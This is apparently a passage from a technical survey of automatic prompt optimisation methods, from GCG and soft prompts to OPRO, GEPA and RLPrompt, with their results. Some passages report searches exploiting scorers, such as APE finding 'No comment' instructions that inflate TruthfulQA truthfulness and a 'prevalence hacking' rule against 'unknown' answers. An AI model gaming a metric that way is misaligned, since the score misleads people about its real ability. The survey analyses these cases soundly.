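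GCG also often stops at a local optimum, a prompt that none of the single-token swaps it tests can improve, even though much better prompts exist. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it repeatedly from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in a large text collection. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, saw an even wider spread with their own extension of GCG, where one neuron's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from random starting prompts. To reduce the problem, they discarded all but one of the prompts every 30 steps and rebuilt the set from the one they kept.

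ADAPT changes GCG in three main ways:

- It builds its starting prompts by beam search, which extends many short texts with likely next tokens and keeps the best, instead of starting from random tokens.
- About half of its steps draw replacements from the model's own predictions instead of the gradient ranking.
- It divides its prompts into groups that do not compete directly for some of the places, so that variants of one early winner cannot take over.

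ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 latents, and a higher activation than the method of Thompson and colleagues on 78.6%. The second comparison puts that method at a disadvantage because the method spreads its prompts over different trade-offs between activation and fluency (how closely the text resembles ordinary language), while the score counted only activation.

Three raters, one of them an author, also judged how clearly the prompts for 60 latents revealed each latent's concept. They rated ADAPT's prompts clearer than GCG's. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered activations without making the prompts noticeably clearer.

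These numbers measure activations rather than correct answers. Some latents activate on only one token in the vocabulary, which may make local optima more of a problem here than in a search for prompts that improve accuracy.

### Recent token search for better answers

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, applied gradient-guided token search to ordinary tasks with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They give each prompt p an "energy",

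U(p) = −log P(p) − Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | p, xᵢ),

where P(p) is the probability a language model gives to the prompt as a piece of text, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the training questions and answers. A low-energy prompt makes the right answers probable and reads like normal language.

The search visits the prompt's positions in random order. At each one it draws a replacement token, favouring tokens with a high estimated gain and penalising those whose embeddings are far from the current token's. In the toy example, the penalty would count against "plot". The search then computes the true energy and accepts or rejects the swap, sometimes accepting a worse prompt so that it can escape local optima.

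Zhou and Ou also run several copies of the search at once. Copies at a higher "temperature" accept worse prompts more readily, so they explore more widely. Neighbouring copies occasionally exchange prompts. On a task of completing a line of poetry, a single copy got stuck near a wrong line, while the full set found the right one.

In the main test, Zhou and Ou started from instructions that APE had produced with a language model. Average accuracy on 24 simple tasks rose from 60.04% to 63.23%, with the largest gains where the original instruction had misdescribed the task. On some tasks the search lowered the energy but also lowered accuracy, because it had fitted a very small set of examples. Zhou and Ou say the method requires a lot of computation.

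Reasoning tasks add a difficulty because the answer depends on text the model writes first. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025), a software toolkit, has a small model write out its reasoning, measures the loss on the final answer, and backpropagates it through the reasoning to the prompt. The reasoning, like the prompt, consists of discrete tokens, so the gradient applies only to the reasoning already written and does not account for how a different prompt would have changed it.

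### PEZ

Soft prompt training adjusts vectors directly instead of swapping tokens. A trained soft prompt can be converted to text by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding, but Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that this loses all of the gain from training. Token embeddings are sparse in the embedding space, so the nearest one can be far from the trained vector.

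Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ that brings real tokens into every step of training. It keeps a continuous copy of the prompt and repeats the following cycle:

1. Replace each vector in the continuous copy with the nearest token embedding.
2. Run the model on these real tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient step to the continuous copy, not to the real tokens.

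At the end, PEZ converts the continuous copy to tokens once more and returns the text.

The continuous copy matters because single steps are often too small to reach another token. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 0 and 1, and each step adds 0.2. A method that returns to the nearest token after every step keeps moving to 0.2 and returning to 0. In PEZ, the continuous copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1.

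Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. On SST-2, the template alone scored 80.8%, PEZ 88.1% and a soft prompt 93.4%. A variant of AutoPrompt that returns to the nearest token after every step scored 87.6%, so the continuous copy made little difference on this task. It helped more on AG News, a news topic classification task, where PEZ led the other token methods by about two points. Wen and colleagues left out AutoPrompt's exact test of shortlisted tokens because they thought it required too much computation, so the comparison does not show that PEZ beats the original AutoPrompt.

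PEZ can also fail completely. Patel and colleagues tried it with T5-small, a small Google model, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. In the best of five trials PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while a soft prompt scored 62%. But about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model would score about 62% by always answering "yes" and about 38% by always answering "no". The soft prompt may therefore have taught the model only which answer is more common.

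### Soft prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used the simplest form of soft prompt, with trained vectors only at the start of the input. A five-vector prompt has 20,480 trainable numbers for the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights. Most of their experiments used 100 vectors and 30,000 training steps.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning on small models but matched it on the largest. The prompt's starting values and length also mattered less as models grew. Starting from the embeddings of the answer labels worked better than starting from random numbers on smaller models but not on the largest, which performed strongly even with a prompt of one vector.

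Another experiment shows how output format can hide an ability. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text, and every output in that training began with a special marker. On many tasks, some mid-sized versions never produced a valid label with soft prompts, so they scored 0%. Lester and colleagues then trained the models further to continue ordinary text and froze them again. After that, soft prompts worked reliably at every size. The extra training contained no examples of the tasks, so the zeros probably reflected the output format more than an inability to understand the passages.

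Testing a soft prompt on a different kind of text can show how much its score depends on its training examples. Lester and colleagues trained a soft prompt on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on six other question sets. On questions from school textbooks, it scored 66.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 54.3 for fine-tuning. It was also ahead on three other sets, by about one point or less, and slightly behind on two. The textbook result suggests that the soft prompt had picked up fewer quirks of the training set than the fine-tuned model had.

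The trained vectors reveal little about how the prompt works. Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to each vector and found clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole made little sense. The words "science" and "technology" came up often in prompts trained on BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions are about nature or science.

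### Choosing a method

Soft prompt tuning is the natural choice when the weights are available and only the score matters. It is easier to optimise than a token search, and it scored higher in Wen and colleagues' tests. But users cannot type a soft prompt, so an evaluator cannot infer from its score what they could achieve by typing.

Among methods that produce a prompt people can paste into an ordinary interface, PEZ needs the least computation per step, with one forward and one backward run. AutoPrompt and GCG need many more runs, but they check swaps exactly, so they catch errors like the one in the toy example. They suit tasks with short, known answers, where the search can directly measure the probability of the right answer. BayesPO is better for improving an instruction that already works fairly well.

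All the token methods can get stuck in local optima, so several runs from different starting points give a better estimate of what a method can find than a single run. The hand-written prompt should also stay among the final candidates. Keeping it would have avoided AutoPrompt's 34-point loss on capitals, provided it also scored higher on the validation questions.

Longer prompts give the search more freedom to fit its training examples. Yu and colleagues prove that, roughly, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the prompt's length for the result to carry over to new questions. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues used PEZ to write prompts for an image generator, longer prompts always fitted the training objective better, but prompts of about 16 tokens gave the best images.

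Most of these searches return text that is partly or wholly unreadable, which makes it hard to tell whether a prompt clarifies the task or exploits a quirk of the model. A preference for fluent text can help. In a small test on a model with half a billion weights, Zhou and Ou ran ten searches from a random start, using four examples of English sentences translated into classical Chinese. The best run found a Chinese instruction that means "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, many prompts remained incoherent even with a fluency term in the objective.

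A closed model gives no gradients, so a developer can search on an open model and try the resulting text on the closed one, but the search doesn't ensure that the text will work there. Li and colleagues describe an alternative, ZOPO, which tests small variations of a prompt and uses their scores to estimate which direction to move in. This takes many more queries than using gradients, and each query returns far less information than a backward pass.

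## Searching over instructions and examples with a language model

A language model can write new prompts for another model, or for a copy of itself, without any gradients. The methods below use an untrained "optimiser model" to propose readable text, so the task model can be one that is available only through a company's interface. They share a loop:

1. **Propose.** The optimiser model writes one or more candidate prompts.
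2. **Run.** The task model answers a set of questions under each candidate.
3. **Score.** A scorer marks the answers.
4. **Keep.** The search keeps the best candidates and usually starts again from them.

The methods differ mainly in what the optimiser model reads before it writes and in how the search decides which candidates to keep.

### Learning from examples and scores

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, which barely uses the loop. APE gives the optimiser model a few questions with their answers and has it generate instructions that might connect them. By default, APE samples 50 instructions, scores them on a small batch of training questions, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more questions. On 24 simple language tasks, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 81.0% with APE's instructions and 74.9% with human-written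 ones, averaged over the middle half of the results.

Zhou and colleagues also tried asking a language model for variations on the best instructions and repeating the process. The average candidate improved, but the best one tended to stay the same, so they left this step out by default.

An experiment with APE on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shows how such a search can exploit a scorer. When APE searched for instructions that maximised the share of true answers, it found some that made the model give replies such as "No comment". These counted as true, so they raised the score without showing that the model knew more.

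OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gives the optimiser model the 20 best prompts so far at each step, sorted from worst to best with their training scores, along with three example questions. The model then writes eight new prompts. The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction training. Each prompt came at the start of the model's answer.

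| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| "Let's solve the problem." (OPRO's starting prompt) | 60.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." (hand-written) | 71.8 |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." (OPRO) | 80.2 |

OPRO's best prompt scored 46 points higher than no prompt, but only 8 points higher than the best hand-written one. That prompt contains no arithmetic, so the extra correct answers must have come from abilities PaLM 2-L already had. The effect was smaller on text-bison, a related model with instruction training. There, OPRO's best prompt scored 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for a prompt found by APE and 64.4% for the best hand-written one.

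Small changes in wording can have large effects. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4% on PaLM 2-L, although it combines two prompts that scored 71.8% and 60.5%. Researchers searching for prompts therefore can't assume that a prompt similar to a good one will also be good.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that repeating the loop helped a lot. When they generated 50 prompts in a single step, none beat the starting prompt. OPRO found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test, after generating about 40 prompts. This result fits Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that repetition matters most on tasks where the first batch contains no good prompt.

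Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the random questions shown to the optimiser model with ones answered wrongly under earlier prompts, but this made little difference. They concluded that the errors alone gave the optimiser model too little information about their causes.

### Criticising failures

ProTeGi asks the optimiser model explicitly for the cause of each failure. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, used these steps:

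1. Run the current prompt on 64 training questions and collect the wrong answers.
2. Show the optimiser model four errors at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them.
3. Ask for an edited prompt that fixes each problem, and generate two paraphrases of each edit.
4. Draw eight of the new prompts at random for each parent prompt, test them, and keep the best four overall as parents for the next round.

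Keeping several parents instead of one makes this a beam search. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take many queries, so ProTeGi treats step 4 as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each prompt is a machine with an unknown payout, and each test is a pull of the lever. One of the rules the researchers tried, called UCB, next tests the prompt with the highest value of

Q(p) + c√(log t / N(p)),

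where Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score, N(p) is the number of questions it has been tested on, t is the current round of testing and c is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, which keeps one unlucky result from eliminating a good prompt. On a task of detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules, a budget of 25 tests per prompt gave an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.83 with UCB. Dividing the tests equally gave 0.77.

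Across four classification tasks with GPT-3.5, ProTeGi beat the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% and an APE-style search by 3.9%. The 15.3% is somewhat inflated because Pryzant and colleagues reported the best test score among the final prompts, while each task had only one starting prompt. Test scores peaked after about three rounds.

The edits did not always follow from the criticism. In one example, the task model wrongly labelled a sarcastic comment as hate speech, and the optimiser model's criticism was that the prompt assumed hate speech was always explicit. The new prompt was instead a question about whether the text targeted people for their religion, gender or other characteristics. Pryzant and colleagues observe that the optimiser model had used its own knowledge to redefine the concept. If the optimiser model is stronger than the task model, such edits can supply knowledge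 that the task model lacks.

Pryzant and colleagues call these criticisms "gradients", and TextGrad, a later toolkit, takes the analogy further. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, explain it with the chain rule from calculus. If θ is the prompt, ŷ the task model's answer and L the evaluation of that answer, then

∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) × (∂L/∂ŷ).

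The textual version calls a language model three times. In the first call, the model describes how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, which stands in for ∂L/∂ŷ. In the second, it describes how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, which stands in for ∂L/∂θ. In the third, it rewrites the prompt, which corresponds to a step of gradient descent.

### Combining instructions with worked examples

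Many applications call a model several times, for instance once to write a search query and again to answer from the documents found. Each call with its own prompt is called a module. The final score shows whether the whole system succeeded, but not which module's prompt was responsible for the result.

MIPRO, from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), separates writing prompts from choosing between them. It first runs the system on training questions and saves successful runs as worked examples. A language model then writes several instructions for each module. Finally, MIPRO uses a Bayesian model to estimate how each instruction and set of examples affects the score, and uses these estimates to choose the next combination to test.

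Agrawal and colleagues ran the current version, MIPROv2, with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. That allows 324 combinations for one module and over 100,000 for two, which is far too many to test. The Bayesian model initially rates all options as equally promising, then shifts towards those that appear in high-scoring combinations.

### How GEPA works

GEPA also optimises systems with several modules, but it rewrites their instructions using detailed records of what went wrong. Each candidate in its pool is a full set of prompts, one per module. The search repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

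1. Pick a candidate from the pool.
2. Run it on three training questions and save the traces, which include the model's reasoning and the output of any tools.
3. Choose one module. Show the optimiser model its current prompt, its part of the traces and written feedback on the results, and ask for a better prompt.
4. Run the changed system on the same three questions. If the score has improved, add the new candidate to the pool and score it on all the validation questions.

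At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The feedback can be much more informative than a score. On HotpotQA, it lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found, and on IFBench, the constraints the response met and those it broke. GEPA also instructs the optimiser model to include all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task in the new prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from facts in the training examples and feedback that were not necessarily stored in the task model.

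Always revising the candidate with the best average tends to trap the search in a local optimum. GEPA instead looks at which candidates do best on each validation question. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these scores on four questions:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
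| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Every prompt matches the best score on at least one question. But A scores at least as high as C on all four questions and higher on question 3, so A "dominates" C and GEPA drops C from the selection. B stays because it is the only prompt that solves question 4. A and B form the Pareto frontier.

GEPA then picks a parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which each prompt has the top score. A has the top score on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. A search that considered only averages would always revise A, and might never use the strategy that lets B solve question 4. The frontier keeps different strategies available for later revisions. But one lucky answer to a hard question can also keep a poor prompt on the frontier.

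To test this selection rule, Agrawal and colleagues ran the search on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, changing only the rule. Selecting from the frontier raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for a beam search with four candidates.

An optional step called merging combines candidates that have improved different modules. Suppose one descendant of a candidate has a better prompt for writing search queries, and another has a better prompt for summarising documents. If both score at least as well as their common ancestor, GEPA can build a new candidate with both improved prompts. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tasks from 65.2% to 66.4%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 54.9% to 52.4%. On IFBench, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 38.6% to 28.2%, well below the default score of 36.9%. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing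 of the merges, which they had not adjusted for each model.

### GEPA compared with training the weights

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that changes the task model's weights by comparing responses to the same question. For GRPO, they sampled 12 responses per question and trained a small set of added weights, a common way to reduce computation. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. The table gives Qwen3-8B's test scores from the 2026 version of the paper and the number of rollouts GEPA used. HoVer requires finding the documents needed to check a claim, PUPA requires getting help from an outside model without revealing private details, and LiveBench-Math is a regularly updated set of mathematics problems.

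| Task | Default | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 20.00 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
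| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, by up to 19 points, and led by about six points on average. Agrawal and colleagues also report that it used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure compares GRPO's full run with the 678 rollouts GEPA had used when it found its best IFBench prompt. Over its full runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

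The comparison does not show that prompts can generally achieve more than training. GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and fell below the default on IFBench, so these runs are probably weak evidence of how much training could achieve. Agrawal and colleagues tried several training settings, though, and found a similar gap on a simplified version of HoVer when GRPO trained all the weights. GRPO also had less information to learn from. It received a single number per response, whereas GEPA's optimiser model received written feedback, which on HotpotQA and HoVer identified the missing documents. GEPA's leads were largest on those two tasks.

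GRPO led by six points on AIME, but with 150 test responses per method, that lead could easily be due to chance. Every AIME score in the table is also below the 47.33% that Chen measured for the same model before optimisation.

Qwen3-8B was also the optimiser model in these runs, so the prompts contained no knowledge from a stronger model. GEPA's gains must therefore have come from what Qwen3-8B could already do and from the training examples and feedback.

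With GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, GEPA raised the six-task average from 53.0% to 65.2%, compared with 59.1% for TextGrad and 58.7% for MIPROv2. TextGrad had a similar budget but did not receive separate feedback for each module, so this comparison, too, partly measures the value of the feedback.

### Testing the gradient analogy

If criticism works like a gradient, wrong training answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks: difficult science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, puzzles about who is telling the truth. Each search revised the prompt ten times, using three training questions at a time. In some runs the researchers replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones, and in others they left the answers out.

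Wrong answers caused no significant drop in test accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. In six of these, the search adopted every revision without checking it on validation questions. With 30 runs per condition, these comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large drop (0.8 standard deviations). In the other six, the search checked three revisions at a time. These comparisons had only five runs per condition and a 12% chance of detecting a drop of that size, so they are weak evidence that wrong answers don't lower accuracy.

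Leaving out the answers hurt performance on Web of Lies only when the search adopted revisions without checking them. Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly leads to advice that does not depend on the details of any one question, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short.

Two further tests count against the analogy. Gradient descent on 30 questions would normally overfit if it ran long enough, but accuracy on the training questions was about the same after 100 revisions as after the first ten. When the training answers were wrong, the revised prompts did not lead the model to reproduce them either. The researchers also replaced the chain of three requests with a single request for a better prompt. The full chain did significantly better only on Web of Lies, again without validation.

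Asking Claude to improve the prompt, without showing it any questions, significantly raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic tasks. The new prompts could not contain information from the training answers, so these gains are good evidence of abilities that the starting prompt had not brought out. Feedback from training questions further improved accuracy on arithmetic.

Melcer and colleagues also examined an especially successful Web of Lies prompt. They tested its eight sections by removing each in turn and by using each alone. The most important section was an instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer, with the reason that the puzzles always have definite solutions. That reason is false, since "unknown" is sometimes correct. But the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown", so discouraging that answer raised the score.

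The researchers traced the instruction to a mistake in the feedback. In that run, a second prompted copy of the model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. The task model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle, and the judge's feedback wrongly described all three as truthful. The next request turned this into a general rule against "unknown", which the search then added to the prompt. Melcer and colleagues call the result "prevalence hacking", because the prompt gains points by steering the model away from a rare answer. But the same section of the prompt also included an instruction to "dig deeper", so some of the gain may have come from better reasoning.

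In a follow-up on Web of Lies, searches that chose among five revisions at each step did significantly better than searches that adopted a single revision without checking it. Checking a single revision and rejecting it if it was worse gave no significant improvement. Validation therefore seems to have helped mostly because there were more candidates to choose from.

These results apply to one model and a fairly simple form of feedback. Melcer and colleagues did not test GEPA, and more specific feedback, such as a list of missing documents, may well need to be correct to help.

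### Comparing elaborate methods with a simple search

If much of the benefit comes from generating candidate prompts and choosing between them, a search that does only this should perform well. Chen compared a search of this kind, DCPS, with the more elaborate methods. DCPS shows an untrained optimiser model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt, scores the prompt on validation questions and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It is essentially APE and includes no criticism, merging or learning from earlier scores.

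The table compares test scores for GEPA and DCPS on Agrawal and colleagues' six tasks. Each task model also wrote its own prompts for DCPS.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, default | Qwen3-8B, GEPA | Qwen3-8B, DCPS | GPT-4.1 Mini, default | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, DCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.33 | 63.33 | 61.33 | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 |
| IFBench | 38.61 | 40.65 | 43.88 | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 |
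| HoVer | 33.67 | 53.33 | 56.67 | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 |
| PUPA | 81.55 | 87.57 | 90.02 | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.33 | 59.33 | 55.33 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 65.01 | 70.57 | 65.08 | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 |
| Average | 51.08 | 62.46 | 62.05 | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 |

The averages are almost equal, but DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts. MIPROv2 did worse than both, averaging 57.57% on Qwen3-8B and 56.85% on GPT-4.1 Mini.

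The tie depends partly on HoVer. DCPS first scored only 44.00% and 45.67% on that task with 620 rollouts, so Chen gave it about as many rollouts as GEPA and reported the longer runs. On the other five tasks, DCPS used about a fifth of GEPA's rollouts and scored roughly one point lower on average. These are single runs, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference.

GEPA's clearest advantages were on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, and extra rollouts did not reliably remove them. With six times as many rollouts on HotpotQA, DCPS rose to 63.67% on GPT-4.1 Mini but fell to 60.33% on Qwen3-8B. On LiveBench-Math, three times as many rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score. The search had more chances to find prompts that happened to suit the validation questions.

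DCPS did better than GEPA on IFBench and PUPA, with much shorter prompts. For GPT-4.1 Mini on PUPA, its prompts were 270 tokens long and GEPA's were 1,180. Chen found that GEPA's prompt was full of special cases from the training traces that did not carry over to the test.

Chen also compared StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts, with a version that froze that model and left the rest of the method unchanged. With Gemma 1.1 7B as the task model, average accuracy on a group of standard classification tasks was 76.7% with training and 77.1% without it. Training raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 54.1% to 55.9%. On a set of short instruction tasks, the trained version scored 48.7% and the frozen version 44.3%, but the frozen version reached 48.6% when run for about three times as long.

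A large gain from GEPA or a trained prompt writer is therefore weak evidence that its more elaborate parts are necessary. To show that they are, a study needs to compare the method with a simple search that has the same budget and optimiser model. An evaluator who only wants a high elicited score can sensibly start with a simple search. GEPA is more likely to be worth the extra rollouts when a task has several stages and the feedback can show where a run failed.

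## Training a small policy to compose a prompt token by token

An untrained optimiser model can propose only the kinds of prompts it can already write. In 2022, several groups instead trained small policies to build prompts one token at a time, using only the task model's scores as feedback. Most of their experiments used RoBERTa or GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to current models.

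### Prompt writing as a decision process

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats writing a prompt as a series of choices. The state is the list of tokens chosen so far, and the action is the next token. A five-token prompt takes five steps, and the policy receives a reward only after the last one, based on how well the task model answers training questions using the finished prompt.

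Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy picks token a in state s. The probability of a whole prompt z = (z₁, …, z_T) is the product of its token probabilities, so

log P(z) = Σₜ log π(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

Training adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise the expected reward, J = Σ P(z) R(z), where the sum runs over all possible prompts. Only P(z) depends on θ. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient with respect to θ is

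∇J = Σ R(z) ∇P(z) = Σ P(z) R(z) ∇log P(z) = the average of R(z) ∇log P(z) over prompts sampled from the policy.

R(z) appears only as a number that multiplies the gradient, which is why querying the task model is enough.

With a handful of samples this estimate is very noisy. Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, reduce the noise by subtracting the average reward. For I sampled prompts, they use

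∇J ≈ 1/(I − 1) × Σₖ (R(zₖ) − R̄) ∇log P(zₖ).

If four prompts score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the first two become less probable and the last two more probable. Subtracting a constant doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities always sum to one and so ∇log P averages to zero. The average R̄ includes each prompt's own reward, which shrinks the estimate slightly, and dividing by I − 1 instead of I corrects for this.

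Diao and colleagues' policy is just a table that gives each of 100 words and phrases from the training text a probability at each of 50 positions. They tested it on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface. With Davinci, the largest version, the average score over eleven tasks was 44.0 with hand-written prompts, 49.8 with worked examples and 55.0 with learned prompts. The calls for the learned prompts cost about $160, compared with $25 for the hand-written ones.

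### Soft Q-learning

Diao and colleagues' table had only 100 entries per position. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* that policy gradients rarely work from scratch with a full vocabulary, because most sampled texts are gibberish that earns no reward. They propose soft Q-learning, which RLPrompt adopts.

A language model's output layer assigns a number, Q(s, a), to each possible next token a, given the preceding tokens s. The model normally converts these numbers into probabilities. Soft Q-learning also treats each number as an estimate of the future reward from choosing a. It defines the value of a state as V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), so the policy chooses a with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

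The method maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping the choices random. Without discounting of later rewards, the best policy satisfies

V(s) = r − log π(a | s) + V(s′)

at every step, where r is the reward for that step and s′ is the next state. Adding up these equations over a whole prompt cancels the values in the middle and leaves

log P(z) = R(z) − V(start).

The best policy therefore makes each prompt's probability proportional to exp R(z), instead of putting all the probability on one prompt. A prompt with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Deng and colleagues multiplied their classification rewards by five, which raises this factor to about 148.

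Training pushes the policy towards this equation. For each position t in a sampled prompt, it reduces the loss

½ × (R(z) − V̄(sₜ) − Σ log π)²,

where the sum covers the tokens from position t to the end and V̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy. If a prompt earns more than its current probability warrants, the update makes its tokens more probable. The final reward trains the first token as directly as the last, and each update adjusts Q for the whole vocabulary. Guo and colleagues combine this loss with a version that covers one step at a time.

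### The network and the classification reward

RLPrompt's policy is distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights, plus a network inserted just before its output layer. Deng and colleagues froze distilGPT-2 and trained only the added network, which has 3.1 million weights. After training, they discarded the network and kept the prompt it had produced.

The classification reward is an average over the training examples. Each example contributes 200 × gap if the prediction is correct and 180 × gap if it is wrong. The gap is the probability of the right label minus that of the most probable wrong label, so it is negative for wrong predictions.

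This piecewise reward is meant to stop the policy from finding prompts that make one label very probable whatever the input, but with these weights it can still favor such prompts. Suppose a prompt makes the model label both a positive and a negative review "great", with gaps of 0.98 and −0.98. Its average reward is (196 − 176.4)/2 = 9.8, while a prompt that classifies both reviews correctly with gaps of 0.04 gets only 8. Deng and colleagues chose the final prompts by validation accuracy, which guards against such cases. In their tests on two tasks, the piecewise reward also led to good prompts more consistently across five runs.

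### Normalising the reward for each input

RLPrompt also composes prompts for text style transfer, where the task model rewrites a sentence in another style, such as turning a negative review into a positive one. Some sentences need only one word changed and earn high rewards under almost any prompt, while others earn low rewards even under good prompts.

RLPrompt samples separate prompts for each sentence. The table shows an invented case with two prompts per sentence and rewards out of 100.

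| Sentence | Prompt | Reward | Reward minus overall mean | z-score within sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 96 | +36 | +1 |
| Easy | B | 84 | +24 | −1 |
| Hard | C | 40 | −20 | +1 |
| Hard | D | 20 | −40 | −1 |

If training compares every reward with the overall mean of 60, it reinforces B, the worse prompt for the easy sentence, and discourages C, the better prompt for the hard one. The policy mostly learns which sentences are easy. The z-score subtracts the mean of the rewards for the same sentence and divides by their standard deviation, so training reinforces both A and C.

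In a test with distilGPT-2 as the task model, normalised rewards gave better and steadier results over five runs. Without them, training often collapsed until the researchers retuned the reward scale. But the division can also make a difference that is pure noise count as much as a real one, because rewards of 90.1 and 89.9 would also become +1 and −1.

### Few-shot classification

Deng and colleagues tested RLPrompt on RoBERTa-large with 16 training and 16 validation examples per class. The table shows percentage accuracy on film reviews (SST-2), product reviews (CR) and news topics (AG News), along with the average over seven tasks. Black-box tuning trains soft prompts without gradients from the task model.

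| Method | SST-2 | CR | AG News | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 82.8 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
| Hand-written instructions | 89.0 | 80.8 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| Worked examples | 85.9 | 85.5 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 75.0 | 57.5 | 65.7 | 56.7 |
| Soft prompt | 73.8 | 75.9 | 82.6 | 69.2 |
| Black-box tuning, text and 50 soft tokens | 89.1 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.6 | 73.3 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
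| RLPrompt, two tokens | 90.3 | 87.4 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 92.5 | 89.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 |

The average for hand-written instructions is recalculated from the seven scores, which do not match the published figure of 58.5.

On SST-2, RLPrompt scored 9.7 points higher than the short hand-written prompt but only 3.5 points higher than the instructions. Deng and colleagues also built prompts by hand from words that kept appearing in the learned ones, and one of these, the single word "Absolutely", scored 91.7%. That word carries no information about any particular review, so RoBERTa must already have been able to classify most of the reviews correctly.

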